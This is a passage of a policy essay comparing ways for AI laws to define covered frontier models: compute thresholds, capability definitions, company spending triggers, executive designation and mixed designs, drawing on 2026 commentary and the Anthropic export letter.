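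Companies can also lobby over a trigger, but outsiders can read the resulting rule and work out who benefits. For example, New York's March 2026 amendments openly dropped distilled models from the RAISE Act. Outsiders cannot check this when the decision is secret. The Blaze's *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026), an opinion piece from the populist right, asks how much technical judgement a republic should outsource to its security bureaucracy.

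Designation can make it clearer who is accountable when the rules don't cover a dangerous model. If the model stays below an automatic threshold, its developer has complied with the law and no official has made a decision about it, since the legislature set the threshold, perhaps years earlier. If an authority reviewed the model and decided not to designate it, voters and legislators know whom to question, provided they can find out that the review took place.

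### Compute as a first filter

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, defends compute as a first filter. It argues that thorough capability tests are expensive and that showing a model lacks a skill is much harder than showing it has one. For billing, cloud companies already record how long customers use their chips, and a regulator could check a developer's compute figure against those records. A high figure also suggests that the developer can afford to comply.

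In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (2025), written for a Californian working group, the Institute for Law & AI suggests judging a definition partly by how well it tracks risk, resists circumvention, stays clear and adapts to change. Compute does well on clarity but is weaker at tracking risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a compute filter would miss a company running hundreds of small models together as a team, each trained with too little compute to count, even though the team might be more dangerous than one large model.

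Defenders can reply that the threshold should be lower. According to the institute's article, improvements after the main training run can be worth 5 to 30 times as much training compute. A law that counted only the main run but aimed to catch models as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations would then need a threshold of 2 × 10^25 at the lower end of that range:

10^26 / 5 = 2 × 10^25

At the upper end, it would need one of about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the European figure:

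10^26 / 30 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

Even this filter would miss specialised biological models, some of which need so little compute that the institute doubts a threshold would be practical for them.

### A capability definition that a federal centre keeps current

Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop a definition based on the capabilities that create the risks, in consultation with industry, and to update it regularly. A single federal definition could also keep state laws from diverging.

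This proposal addresses both kinds of error, since a capability definition could exempt harmless large models and include dangerous small ones. But it shares the drawbacks of any capability test. A developer might learn only after spending hundreds of millions of dollars that it needed safeguards during the training run, and companies would have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider losing that research serious, because the public currently depends on the companies for much of what it knows about these capabilities.

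The centre could reduce the first problem by publishing its definition each January and applying it only to training runs that begin afterwards. But it would need expertise and some independence from both the White House and the companies it consulted. Defining a covered frontier model would be no easier for a different agency. Vinh Nguyen, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, calls this the order's most consequential provision and the hardest to carry out.

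### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would mostly avoid classifying models. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This would catch heavily funded laboratories with no revenue, which SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act leave with only basic duties. Companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, so the legislature would need to update the threshold less often.

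The best argument for company-wide duties is that some risks are not tied to any one model. A foreign government might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A company might also have a very capable agent with little knowledge of biology and a weaker model with dangerous knowledge of it, and the serious risk would arise when someone used them together. Company-wide duties could address all these risks. They would also avoid disputes over when an update becomes a new model, because the company could report at regular intervals on everything it was training or using.

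A company could try to stay below $1 billion by splitting its spending between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. Their definition of the relevant research is harder to apply. It includes work with the foreseeable aim of giving a model reasoning ability comparable to a typical human's, so accountants could not settle every case.

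Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about under-inclusion. If dangerous capabilities spread to cheap models, a law that covers only companies that spend heavily will miss many of those that have them. They admit that they have no very good answer to this, though they think the largest developers would still need rules of their own. A company threshold also doesn't identify which models are too dangerous to release, so officials would need some other way to decide which to block, even if the law covered every large developer.

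According to SmarterX, Ball has since proposed that government-certified independent auditors check each laboratory against its own published safety framework. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, warns that if developers choose and pay their auditors in such schemes, the auditors will compete to cause the least trouble. Certification could prevent this only if the government set demanding rules and withdrew certificates from lenient auditors, which would itself require official discretion.

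### Executive discretion and its critics

The government's export letter to Anthropic in June 2026 drew a wide range of critics. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called the evaluation regime "seemingly arbitrary". The Brennan Center (2026), which works on civil liberties, described the ban as chaotic and suggested it might preview how the administration would regulate AI. RealClearMarkets' *A Safety-Obsessed White House Threatens AI's American Future* (2026) accepts that an order directing agencies to act must leave some gaps, but argues that these were wide enough to let officials design the vetting process as they liked and later redesign it.

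The critics agree less about whether the government should be able to block a model. The James Madison Institute prefers the voluntary testing that the Commerce Department already carried out. The Center for American Progress, Transformer and Bullock accept that officials may need to step in, and object mainly to how officials intervened in this case.

The best defence of discretion is that the danger was new. Congress had passed no law for a model with the hacking skills of Mythos, and officials who believed the threat was urgent could not wait for one. Voluntary testing would not have helped if, as David Sacks said, Anthropic refused to withdraw the model. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) presents the order's official assessments as scaffolding for a workable mandatory regime.

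Bullock replies that the letter could have been justified and still shown why Congress needs to act. Officials had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes, and the company had no due process. An emergency can excuse this once, but it is a weaker excuse for leaving the criteria unpublished months later, when officials have had time to write them down.

But Bullock does not want to eliminate discretion. When xAI met California's requirement to publish a safety framework with a short, general document, the state had no realistic way to demand more. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would have let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for such documents. Bullock praised that power but opposed the draft as written because it would override too many state laws. A law can thus determine automatically whom it covers and still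 need officials to make the duties meaningful.

### Mixed designs

A law can use a trigger for reporting duties and designation for heavier ones, such as approval before release. With the invented figures, a trigger works better when duties are cheap, and reviews work better when duties are expensive. If reporting costs 0.1 a month for each of the 38 models that the trigger covers, the yearly total is about 46. Each month of delay under designation costs 178, so the reports recover their cost if they speed up the decision by about eight days.

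If developers have to report before training, the authority can prepare its tests before the model is finished. Under this design, however, the developer of a dangerous model has only reporting duties until the authority acts. The reports do not cover models below the threshold, so the authority still needs another way to learn about them.

A law can instead impose the full duties by trigger and let a review lift them, as the EU's presumption does. If the review is slow, developers of harmless models stay under the full duties for longer. Letting the status lapse after a deadline would protect them, but in the invented example a missed deadline could free all eight dangerous models from the duties, at a cost of 160 a month.

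The Institute for Law & AI's article describes a version in which crossing a compute threshold triggers a mandatory capability evaluation. If the law also fixes the test and the passing score, officials have little room for favouritism. But developers can no longer know their final status before training, and the law depends on a test that may soon be out of date.

Another option is to use several compute thresholds. The article cites a 2024 proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, under which developers of smaller models would register them and run benchmarks, while developers of larger models would need a permit before training or deployment. Developers could work out their tier in advance. But the heaviest duties would still depend on compute, so a small dangerous model would not need the permit required for a large harmless one.

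Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a law that covers all of a company's risky activities once it has trained a single model with 10^26 operations. This would reach a covered developer's smaller models, which SB 53 leaves out, but there would still be disputes over how to count operations, and the law would still not apply to a company with no model above the threshold.

Any of these designs could include an emergency power. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider letting the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Officials could then restrict a dangerous model that no trigger had caught. But they could also act before anyone had tested their evidence, and a short order might expire before a court could rule on it. If the president's party controlled Congress, an override would do little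 to protect a company the president disliked.
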